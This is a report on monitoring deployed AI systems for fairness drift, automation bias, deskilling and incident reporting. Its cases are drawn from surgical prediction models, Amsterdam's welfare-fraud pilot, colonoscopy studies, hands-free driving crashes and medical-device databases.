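Fairness drift occurs when a model's performance changes differently for different groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, by Davis, Dorn and colleagues, is the most detailed study of it and uses records of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. The researchers trained models on the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. No patient's care depended on these models, so the study measures changes in predictive performance, not harm.

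For some outcomes, the gap between Black and White patients stayed stable even when a model got worse overall. For pneumonia, however, the false-positive rate rose in both groups, and faster for Black patients. The gap in false-positive rates between women and men grew in all three models.

A growing gap between groups does not show which group is worse off. In 2013, women's false-positive rate was 9 to 13 percentage points lower than men's in every model, so the wider gap probably meant relatively more false alarms for men. But the models also missed a larger share of cases among women, so comparing only false alarms would have suggested that the models favoured women. Sensitivity was 14 points lower for women than for men for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia, although the pneumonia estimate was very uncertain.

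The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its overall calibration worsened. They did this twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. For readmission, recalibration returned the gap in false-positive rates between women and men to near its original size. It reduced the gap's growth for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. Recalibration improved the pneumonia model for both Black and White patients but didn't close the gap between them.

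The original pneumonia model's calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration helped men more, and the gap was then larger than in the original model. A hospital that monitored only the gap would have recorded an improvement as predictions for men got worse and a setback when they recovered, so it also needs to monitor each group's performance.

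The study was exploratory. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, and other racial groups were too small to analyse. The researchers also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level than usual. The results are good evidence that a fairness check before deployment can go out of date, but weak evidence about how often this happens or whom it hurts.

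### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to score new welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The city wanted to do better than the Dutch government, which had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, and the city deliberately left out gender and nationality. The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

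Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom its welfare fraud model wrongly flagged, because an unnecessary investigation can itself be harmful. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on several measures.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
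| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as deserving investigation. These labels come from past investigations, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation, so the base rates may themselves be biased.

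The city tested this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then reweighted the training data, which almost eliminated the gap by nationality but widened the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

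The pilot ran from June to August 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the aim had been to reduce them.

The first version of the model was strongly biased against non-Dutch applicants. After reweighting, the model was roughly balanced by nationality in testing, but it became biased against Dutch applicants when it went live. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, and Lighthouse Reports says this bias was still there after the reweighting. For sex, by contrast, the direction of the bias therefore does seem to have reversed in live use.

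Nobody has established why the model flagged too many people and the wrong groups. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this made the cut-off too low, which would explain the excess flags but not why the model flagged the wrong groups. Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, wrongly flagging 22% more women than men would mean 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve.

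The published accounts also disagree about how the model was used. Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. The city could count the people wrongly flagged from the results of investigations alone, but to find those the model wrongly passed over, it would also have needed someone to check the unflagged applications.

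The pilot should count as an incident. The city had chosen its fairness measure in advance, the model failed on it, and real applicants faced investigations as a result. In November 2023 the city ended the pilot and went back to its caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that the caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so ending the pilot may not have made the process any fairer.

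### When does a pattern become an incident?

A patient with a low score or a woman under investigation can't tell from her own case whether the system made an ordinary error or is biased. Someone has to compare cases to find out, which takes time when the group is small.

The margin of error for a sensitivity is about 2 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the sensitivity and n the number of true cases. If the group's sensitivity is around 80%, the hospital needs 4 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.1² = 64 cases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, which takes over six months at ten cases a month. If sensitivity has actually fallen to 60%, the hospital needs 96 cases for the same precision, or nearly ten months of data. Roy and colleagues emphasise that the limit is the number of true cases in the smaller group. A group might include hundreds of patients, but those who never deteriorate provide no information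 about how many cases the model misses.

The hospital can notice a large fall much sooner than it can measure one precisely. The table shows three possible triggers for an investigation.

| Period | Cases in the group | Investigate if the model misses | Chance of a false alarm at 80% sensitivity | Chance of detecting a fall to 60% | Expected extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
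| 1 month | 10 | 4 or more | 12% | 62% | 2 |
| 3 months | 30 | 10 or more | 6% | 82% | 6 |
| 6 months | 60 | 18 or more | 4% | 96% | 12 |

If the hospital monitors ten groups of this size, the monthly trigger will produce about 15 false alarms a year and the three-month trigger two or three. Smaller subgroups, such as women with a migration background, would take even longer to check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes searching the data for the subgroup in which performance has declined most, with a minimum size that clinicians set in advance. This avoids guessing which groups are at risk, but it doesn't solve the shortage of cases.

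Complaints are another source of evidence when nobody has complete data on outcomes. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a group's share of complaints exceeds its share of the people subject to the system's decisions. The test can be repeated as each complaint arrives. For example, if a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and files 17.5% of the complaints, its share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of applicants. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful decision as applicants in general, their rate of harm must be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

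In tests on mortgage and vaccine data, this method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them. But the method depends on the assumption about reporting. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but its harmed members are half as likely to complain, its share of the complaints will look normal. People who fear the welfare office, or who can't see how others fared, may well complain less.

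The case for acting early is strongest for small groups. If the hospital requires the same statistical proof for every group before it acts, a group with five cases a month has to wait twice as long as one with ten, and the delay harms its members. For the group in the example, the fall in sensitivity means the system misses two more patients a month, and staff would have helped one or two of them.

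But acting on weak evidence can do more harm than the bias. Switching off the model would protect nobody in the group, since the model still flags six of the group's ten patients, and staff would lose the alerts that now help about 55 patients a month. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a tool as an open question for researchers and policymakers. At this hospital, a pause would be justified only if the hospital had something better to replace the model.

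Early evidence is a much better reason to investigate than to open an incident. After three months, the hospital could read the records of the ten or twelve patients in the group whom the model missed, and have nurses check similar patients more often in the meantime. If most of the missed patients had readings from the same faulty type of sensor, the hospital would have found a cause and could open an incident without waiting for 64 cases. If it finds no cause in the records, it can keep counting and open an incident once the group's sensitivity is clearly below the agreed limit. The hospital can investigate or open an incident before the EU's large-scale threshold is met, because that threshold concerns reports to the authorities.

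Bias that was present from the start should be held to the same standard as new bias. The care-management algorithm never got worse, so a hospital that compared it only with its past performance would have found no incident, even though Black patients were missing out on care throughout. If the baseline already contains a gap that the organisation would not have accepted had it looked, the incident began when the system went into use.

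## When does the way people use a system count as a failure?

The way people use an output can harm patients as much as a wrong output can, as in the example of the two language groups. But people misjudge some outputs every day, just as models misclassify some cases, and a hospital can't treat each mistake as an incident.

### How use goes wrong

People sometimes accept a wrong output, like the doctor who cancelled a check because of a low score. Automation bias is one reason. People also reject or ignore correct outputs. One cause is alert fatigue, in which people respond less because they get so many alerts, most of them false.

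Staff may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well. Karraz and Shahin (2026) call this "AI Omission Trust" in *MDEF-AI*. They have not tested this hypothesis, but they give a good reason to take it seriously. The log contains any alert a nurse ignores, but if a nurse skips a check because there was no alert, the record shows only that a clinician missed something.

Karraz and Shahin also argue that one remedy for automation bias, making clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice, can't help here because there is no advice to react to. That claim is too strong for their own example of chest X-rays, where a hospital could make radiologists write down a finding for every image before they see any result, including "no findings". The argument works better for a ward model that runs all day, because there is no single moment to ask for a judgment.

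Another problem is use outside the intended purpose. The hospital's model predicts which patients will deteriorate on the ward within a day. If doctors start using low scores to decide who can go home, they are relying on the model for something nobody has tested, and its measured accuracy on the ward may stay normal.

In a failed handover, a person should take control back from an automated system but doesn't do so in time. There may have been no warning, or the person may not have been paying attention. Loss of skill happens more slowly, as people who have relied on a system become worse at doing the task without it. This matters when the system is switched off or wrong.

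### What an override rate hides

One way to monitor this is to track the override rate, the share of alerts that staff reject or ignore. Suppose staff at the hospital act in time on 224 of 320 alerts in one month, and on 224 of 320 again six months later. The override rate is 30% both times.

| | Staff act in time | Staff reject or ignore the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right (80 a month) | 56, later 40 | 24, later 40 |
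| Alert is wrong (240 a month) | 168, later 184 | 72, later 56 |

The number of patients helped has fallen from 56 to 40. This could happen if the hospital cut its night staff and most of the correct alerts came at night. The override rate doesn't change, because staff now respond to more false alarms during the day.

The override rate also has no obviously good value. A perfect team would reject only the 240 false alarms, for an override rate of 75%. A team that helped nobody, because it rejected all 80 correct alerts and 160 of the false ones, would have the same rate.

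The hospital needs to know how often staff respond to correct alerts, which has fallen from 70% to 50% of the time. This drop does as much harm as a fall in the model's sensitivity from 80% to about 57% (100 × 0.57 × 0.70 ≈ 40), but no monitor of the model's inputs and outputs would show it. The apparent sensitivity in the outcome records would rise from 55% to 67%, because staff treat fewer flagged patients in time.

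A fall this large in the response rate is easy to detect if someone counts. With 80 correct alerts a month and a true response rate of 70%, the number of timely responses would fall to 40 by chance in fewer than one month in a thousand. It is harder to find out which alerts were correct, because the patients whom staff treated in time never deteriorated, so someone has to read the notes and judge. A reviewer who reads the notes for 80 alerts will find only about 20 correct ones, enough to estimate the response rate to within 20 percentage points. A reliable monthly figure would require reading the notes for nearly all of the month's alerts.

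Researchers rarely measure reliance this way. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, most of which used short-term measures of task performance. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports. Some work on sepsis alerts used an alert-to-action ratio, which compares the number of alerts with what staff did in response. This is closer to what the hospital needs, but it has the same weakness as the override rate unless someone separates correct alerts from false ones.

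The table also leaves out patients who had no alert. If the ward has 1,000 patients a month, 680 have no alert, and 20 of those deteriorate. Suppose nurses normally notice 17 of the 20 in time. If they come to rely on the model and check the other patients less often, they might notice only 10. Seven more patients a month would come to harm, and none of them would appear in the alert log. The hospital could detect this only by tracking something else, such as how often nurses take the pulse and blood pressure of patients without an alert.

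### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

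Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used the recommendations, although they didn't have to.

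These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group had correct ones. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed group's first-choice accuracy on the other three cases was about 29 points lower. But the comparison group was getting correct advice, which presumably helped, so a doctor who recognised and ignored every wrong recommendation would still have been at a disadvantage. Only the harm done by bad advice is automation bias, and the trial can't separate it from the loss of good advice because it had no group without AI.

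*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, which did compare correct and wrong advice with a baseline of no advice. Among 223 healthcare professionals, correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. (The factor of ten must refer to the odds, unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time without help.)

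Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the clearest experimental estimate, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents, also found that more advanced training in radiology was strongly protective. General training in AI did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan, but there was no untrained group to show whether the course helped.

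The researchers chose to make the advice wrong often, in half the cases in one arm of the Pakistani trial and in 30% of the later mammograms. If advice were wrong in only 5% of cases, a 29-point drop in accuracy on those cases would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points. Each error could have a larger effect, though, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare. These experiments are good evidence that competent clinicians accept wrong advice, but they don't reliably show how often this harms patients.

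Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 US doctors access to a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have rejected correct answers or asked the model less useful questions.

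A hospital with the same result would be wasting money on the model, but calling this an incident would be odd because its patients would be no worse off than before. The fall in the number of patients helped, from 56 to 40, is different because the hospital had come to depend on those responses. A baseline for how people use a system is therefore as necessary as one for the model.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

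The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, they introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in three months afterwards.

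The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

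The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might just have changed their habits.

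The objection about workload is weaker because the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues explain that these rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that the study did not record, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

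Another result from the same study is harder to explain by a loss of skill alone. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the tool helps at all, something was lowering detection even when the AI was on. The cause could have been a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for, or a change in the patients or clinics unrelated to AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

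A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the tool and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the start.

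The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

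In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation" because doctors who rely on a tool to spot polyps may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as viewing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or misleading. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

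A clinic can know it has a problem without knowing the cause. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. A clinic that had done so would have seen its unaided detection rate drop by a fifth. Patients examined without AI would have been worse off whether the cause was lost skill, changed habits or a crowded schedule. A clinic that uses AI for every patient wouldn't notice such a drop until the tool broke down, so it needs to measure unaided performance before it introduces the tool and occasionally afterwards.

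### A fatal crash in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 mode, so the driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers this crash and one in Philadelphia eight days later.

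A camera in the Ford tracked the driver's eyes. In the last five seconds, as the car covered about 167 metres, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. Three glances at the road lasted at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

The system alerts drivers who look away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for most of a journey without an alert, as long as each look away lasted less than five seconds. The driver in San Antonio had received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash.

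The handover failed because the car never signalled the driver to take over. Its automatic emergency braking was on but did not detect the Honda, and investigators concluded that the system probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night when the car was travelling at motorway speed. The braking system, the driver-monitoring timer and the hands-free mode all seem to have worked roughly as Ford had designed them, and each relied on the driver to deal with what it did not cover.

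### User error or bad design?

The case for blaming the driver is strong. Drivers using BlueCruise remain responsible for watching the road, and the NTSB found that this driver had adequate opportunity to see the Honda and avoid it. The driver of the car ahead had just avoided it. The official probable cause is the driver's failure to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance" on the hands-free system. In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

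The investigators also faulted the design. They concluded that Ford's monitoring did not effectively limit distraction and recommended that Ford detect short looks away that add up over time. They criticised Ford for permitting hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced speed limits and for letting drivers set the car to cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit. They named the poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing cause of the Philadelphia crash. Such recommendations make sense only if a better design would change what drivers do.

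Other evidence suggests that design and working conditions affect reliance. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which people over-relied on AI less often if they had to commit to their own answer first. They also cite research in which advice had more influence on clinicians under a heavier mental load. Strong and colleagues reviewed 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty, and 22 of them found that some formats made people over-rely on the AI or added to their mental load. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points to doctors' incentives. A doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer.

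Workload alone could explain the hospital's fall from 56 patients helped to 40. Suppose staff have time to respond to 224 alerts a month and can't tell which are correct. With 320 alerts, they respond to 70% of the correct ones. If false alarms rise from 240 to 368, there are 448 alerts, and staff respond to only 50% of the correct ones. They are as diligent as before, but 16 more patients a month go without timely help. Telling nurses to take alerts more seriously wouldn't help. In this scenario, a model monitor would at least show the extra false alarms.

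Individual records can't show whether one careless nurse is the problem. If 20 nurses each receive four correct alerts a month and respond to 70% on average, about a third will miss two or more in an ordinary month. A manager who investigated each of those nurses would mostly be looking at the effects of chance. Only the total for the ward shows that something has changed, and a change across the whole ward is unlikely to come from one person's attitude.

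Investigators also need data to assign blame, because the first account of an event can be wrong. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver told police the self-driving software was on. Federal investigators said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). This doesn't rule out a design problem. If the driver sincerely believed the software was in control, the case resembles ISO's example of a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off.

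After the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, police and investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise had been on. Ford learned of one crash from a message board post and of the other from the investigators.

So an organisation should not make blame part of its test for an incident, as the Commission's draft guidance does when it excludes "unexpected" errors by users. That exclusion forces the organisation to decide the cause before anyone has investigated. The San Antonio crash was an incident whether the driver, Ford or both were at fault. The hospital should likewise open an incident when nurses' response rate to correct alerts falls to 50%, and then investigate whether the reason is staffing, false alarms, the display or the nurses. A single missed correct alert, which happens 24 times a month at a response rate of 70%, needs its own investigation only if the patient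 is seriously harmed or the circumstances are unusual.

### Can "behavioural drift" be measured?

Hsieh (2026), in *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care*, proposes the term "AI-mediated behavioral drift" for changes in how professionals work that develop gradually after an AI system is introduced and come to seem normal. For example, professionals may look at a risk score before looking at the patient, or reuse AI-written summaries without revising them enough. Hsieh distinguishes this drift from automation bias, which is relying too much on an output in a particular judgment.

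The idea is plausible and the distinction is useful, because a habit can spread through a ward without any single decision looking wrong. But the definition covers attention, trust, communication, documentation, escalation and accountability, which can change in different directions. Nurses might trust the model more and also call doctors sooner, and it is unclear whether that would count as drift. Hsieh presents the term as provisional and suggests possible indicators, such as patterns of overrides and how often staff notice that an output doesn't match the patient. None has been validated, and override patterns have the weakness described above.

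A change in behaviour may also be an improvement. For example, staff who stop responding to a type of alert that is always false have learned to ignore an uninformative signal. The readers in the FAMOS study who came to agree with the AI more often may also have improved. "Drift" suggests a decline, so calling a change "drift" can prejudge whether it is a failure.

To make it measurable, a hospital would have to choose one behaviour, record how common it was when the system went into use, and measure it separately for right and wrong outputs. Suppose the hospital produces 1,000 discharge letters a month from AI drafts, and 100 of the drafts contain a serious error. At first, staff correct 80 of the 100, so 20 faulty letters go out. A year later, the supplier has improved the model and only 60 drafts contain a serious error, but staff now correct only half of them, so 30 faulty letters go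 out.

The model has improved, staff sign more drafts without changes, and everyone saves time. A hospital that tracked only unedited drafts could read their increase as a sign of either better drafts or careless staff. The share of faulty drafts that staff correct fell from 80% to 50%, which shows that staff also became worse at catching errors.

Finding 60 faulty drafts means checking all 1,000 letters against the patients' records. It takes less work to give doctors practice drafts with known errors. If 20 doctors each review five, the hospital can estimate a correction rate of around 80% to within about eight percentage points. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift, so the true rate is likely to be lower. But if the hospital repeats the test every few months under the same conditions, it would still notice a fall from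 80% to 50%.

The hospital could then open an incident because staff were correcting too few errors, without deciding whether their behaviour had "drifted". The term is most useful as a reminder to keep measuring after the first few months, when a new system no longer gets much attention.

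## What do incident records show?

Most incident records begin when somebody notices that something went wrong, suspects an AI system and reports it. This favours sudden events with an identifiable victim, whereas drift is usually gradual and has no identifiable victim. Most records don't come from measurement, such as a hospital giving its doctors practice drafts with known errors to test whether they are getting worse at catching them.

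Most of the available evidence comes from four kinds of record.

| Record | Who reports | Can it reveal drift? | Can it reveal bias? | Can it reveal failures of human-AI interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | Journalists, whose articles the public and editors submit | Rarely | Yes, if an outsider has compared many cases | Yes, if an investigation has published the details |
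| US medical-device reports | Mainly manufacturers, also hospitals and patients | No category exists for it | No, because nobody tracks errors by group | In part, as "use" problems |
| Hospital safety reports | Staff | Only if someone pools many reports | Only if someone pools many reports | Yes, if the reporter knows AI was involved |
| California's self-driving car reports | Companies testing the cars | Possibly, as more collisions per mile | No | Barely, because driver-assistance systems fall outside the rule |

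### Press-based databases

The AI Incident Database had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted a random sample of 200 by how the harm came about. Three of the study's six mechanisms are intentional: people build a system to do harm, misuse an ordinary one, or attack one. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes harm because of where an organisation has deployed it. In Chicago, for example, alerts from a gunfire detector sent police out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and officers then took longer to reach emergency callers.

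AI failures were the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. Hoffmann defines an AI failure as an error, a malfunction, a decline in performance or biased output, so the total doesn't show how many involved drift. In another 48 incidents, it was impossible to tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused a harmless one.

The best-documented cases of bias and poor oversight are in the database because somebody eventually looked at many decisions together. One concerns an English test for immigrants to the UK. The testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others, and the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. The company declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas. A reviewer who heard only one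 recording might have found the software's result plausible, but a cheating rate of 97% should have made anyone doubt the software.

In Arkansas, an algorithm set how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained repeatedly, but the agency and the supplier found the errors only when a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

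Few entries are that detailed. In February 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case from a Nevada hospital, where a sepsis alert had reportedly prompted staff to give fluids to a dialysis patient, for whom they could be dangerous. A clinician stepped in before the patient was harmed. The entry is based on one press report, and both the developer and the system are unknown. The alert could have been an ordinary false alarm, or it could have resulted from drift or from a design that did not account for dialysis. Classifying the incident would probably require the hospital's data.

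The database's editors acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) that uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable when the evidence is public reporting. The database also invites developers and deployers to add their own accounts, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official responses.

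Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) collected health-care incidents from public repositories and found 295 unique ones from 2012 to 2025, about 21 a year, mostly in the US and UK. They sorted the incidents into types such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation, and concluded that under-reporting is a serious problem. In *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May (2025) looked closely at four cases: an algorithm that delayed transplants for Black patients, a transcription tool that made up text, a health chatbot that gave inaccurate information, and a chatbot that promoted disordered eating among teenagers. An outsider can observe or test all four of these failures, but can't test whether a hospital's warning model has lost ten points of sensitivity.

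Some entries record studies rather than events. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to explain why each one counts. *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026), the monitor's entry on an Oxford-led study of chatbots' medical advice, classed it as an incident because the outputs "have led or could lead to health harm". Two months later, *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026) did the same with another study. Neither explanation identifies an injured patient. The OECD defines something that could lead to harm as a hazard, so these entries make the incident count depend partly on how many studies get into the news.

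Incident records mostly omit failures inside organisations. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025), an analysis of 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024, acknowledges this gap and attributes it to low disclosure by developers, adopters and government bodies. Companies say little even about incidents that are already public. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* checked whether 307 database entries involving 21 US-listed companies appeared in the companies' later securities filings. The companies specifically disclosed only four, and another three appeared through a related legal consequence. Filings therefore can't fill the gaps in press coverage, though the omissions aren't evidence of concealment, because securities law doesn't require companies to list every mishap.

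### US medical-device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database, MAUDE, of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

Between 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE received at least 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 218 reports (82%). These are not strong evidence of data drift, because in 203 of them the device captured no data, typically because a part had moved, broken or overheated. The other 15 concerned flawed data, such as images with parts cut off. Errors by the algorithm accounted for 25 reports. A single model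 of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so the early record largely reflects mechanical problems with that model.

Use problems were much rarer than device problems but more often harmful.

| Cause | Reports | Reports with harm to a patient | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use problem | 18 | 10 | 56% |

The ratio is about 4.2. Some of the use problems involved a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. Five people got a "normal" reading while having a heart attack, and at least one of them delayed seeking help because of it. The manufacturer attributed these cases to user error, since the label said the device couldn't detect heart attacks.

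The reporting rules probably exaggerate the ratio. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a harmless mistake by a user is not a malfunction and will usually go unreported. If use problems harmed patients only 13% of the time, ten harmful cases would imply about 75 use problems, so 57 unreported harmless mistakes would account for the whole difference. The figures show that use problems can seriously hurt people, but they are weak evidence that a use problem is four times as dangerous as a device problem.

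Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% were classed as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. The reports were very concentrated, with a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes together accounting for 594, or 63%. The four product types with the most reports accounted for 82%, which contradicts the paper's statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

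MAUDE has no way to record concept drift or a change in the patient population, because neither is an "adverse event". A manufacturer that discovered the warning model's performance had fallen from 80% to 70% would have to report it as events involving individual patients or as an ordinary malfunction. The database doesn't track whether errors affect one group more than others. Plotting reports over time to find a decline would also be difficult, because 32% of the reports have no event date and none gives a location.

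Incident records do include interaction failures, but often in the wrong category. Babic and colleagues found "malfunctions" that were really user errors, such as a man putting an expired cartridge of test strips into his glucose monitor. They also describe a hypothetical case in which doctors ignore a triage tool because they find it useless. This would never reach the database because nobody would think of it as a malfunction to report.

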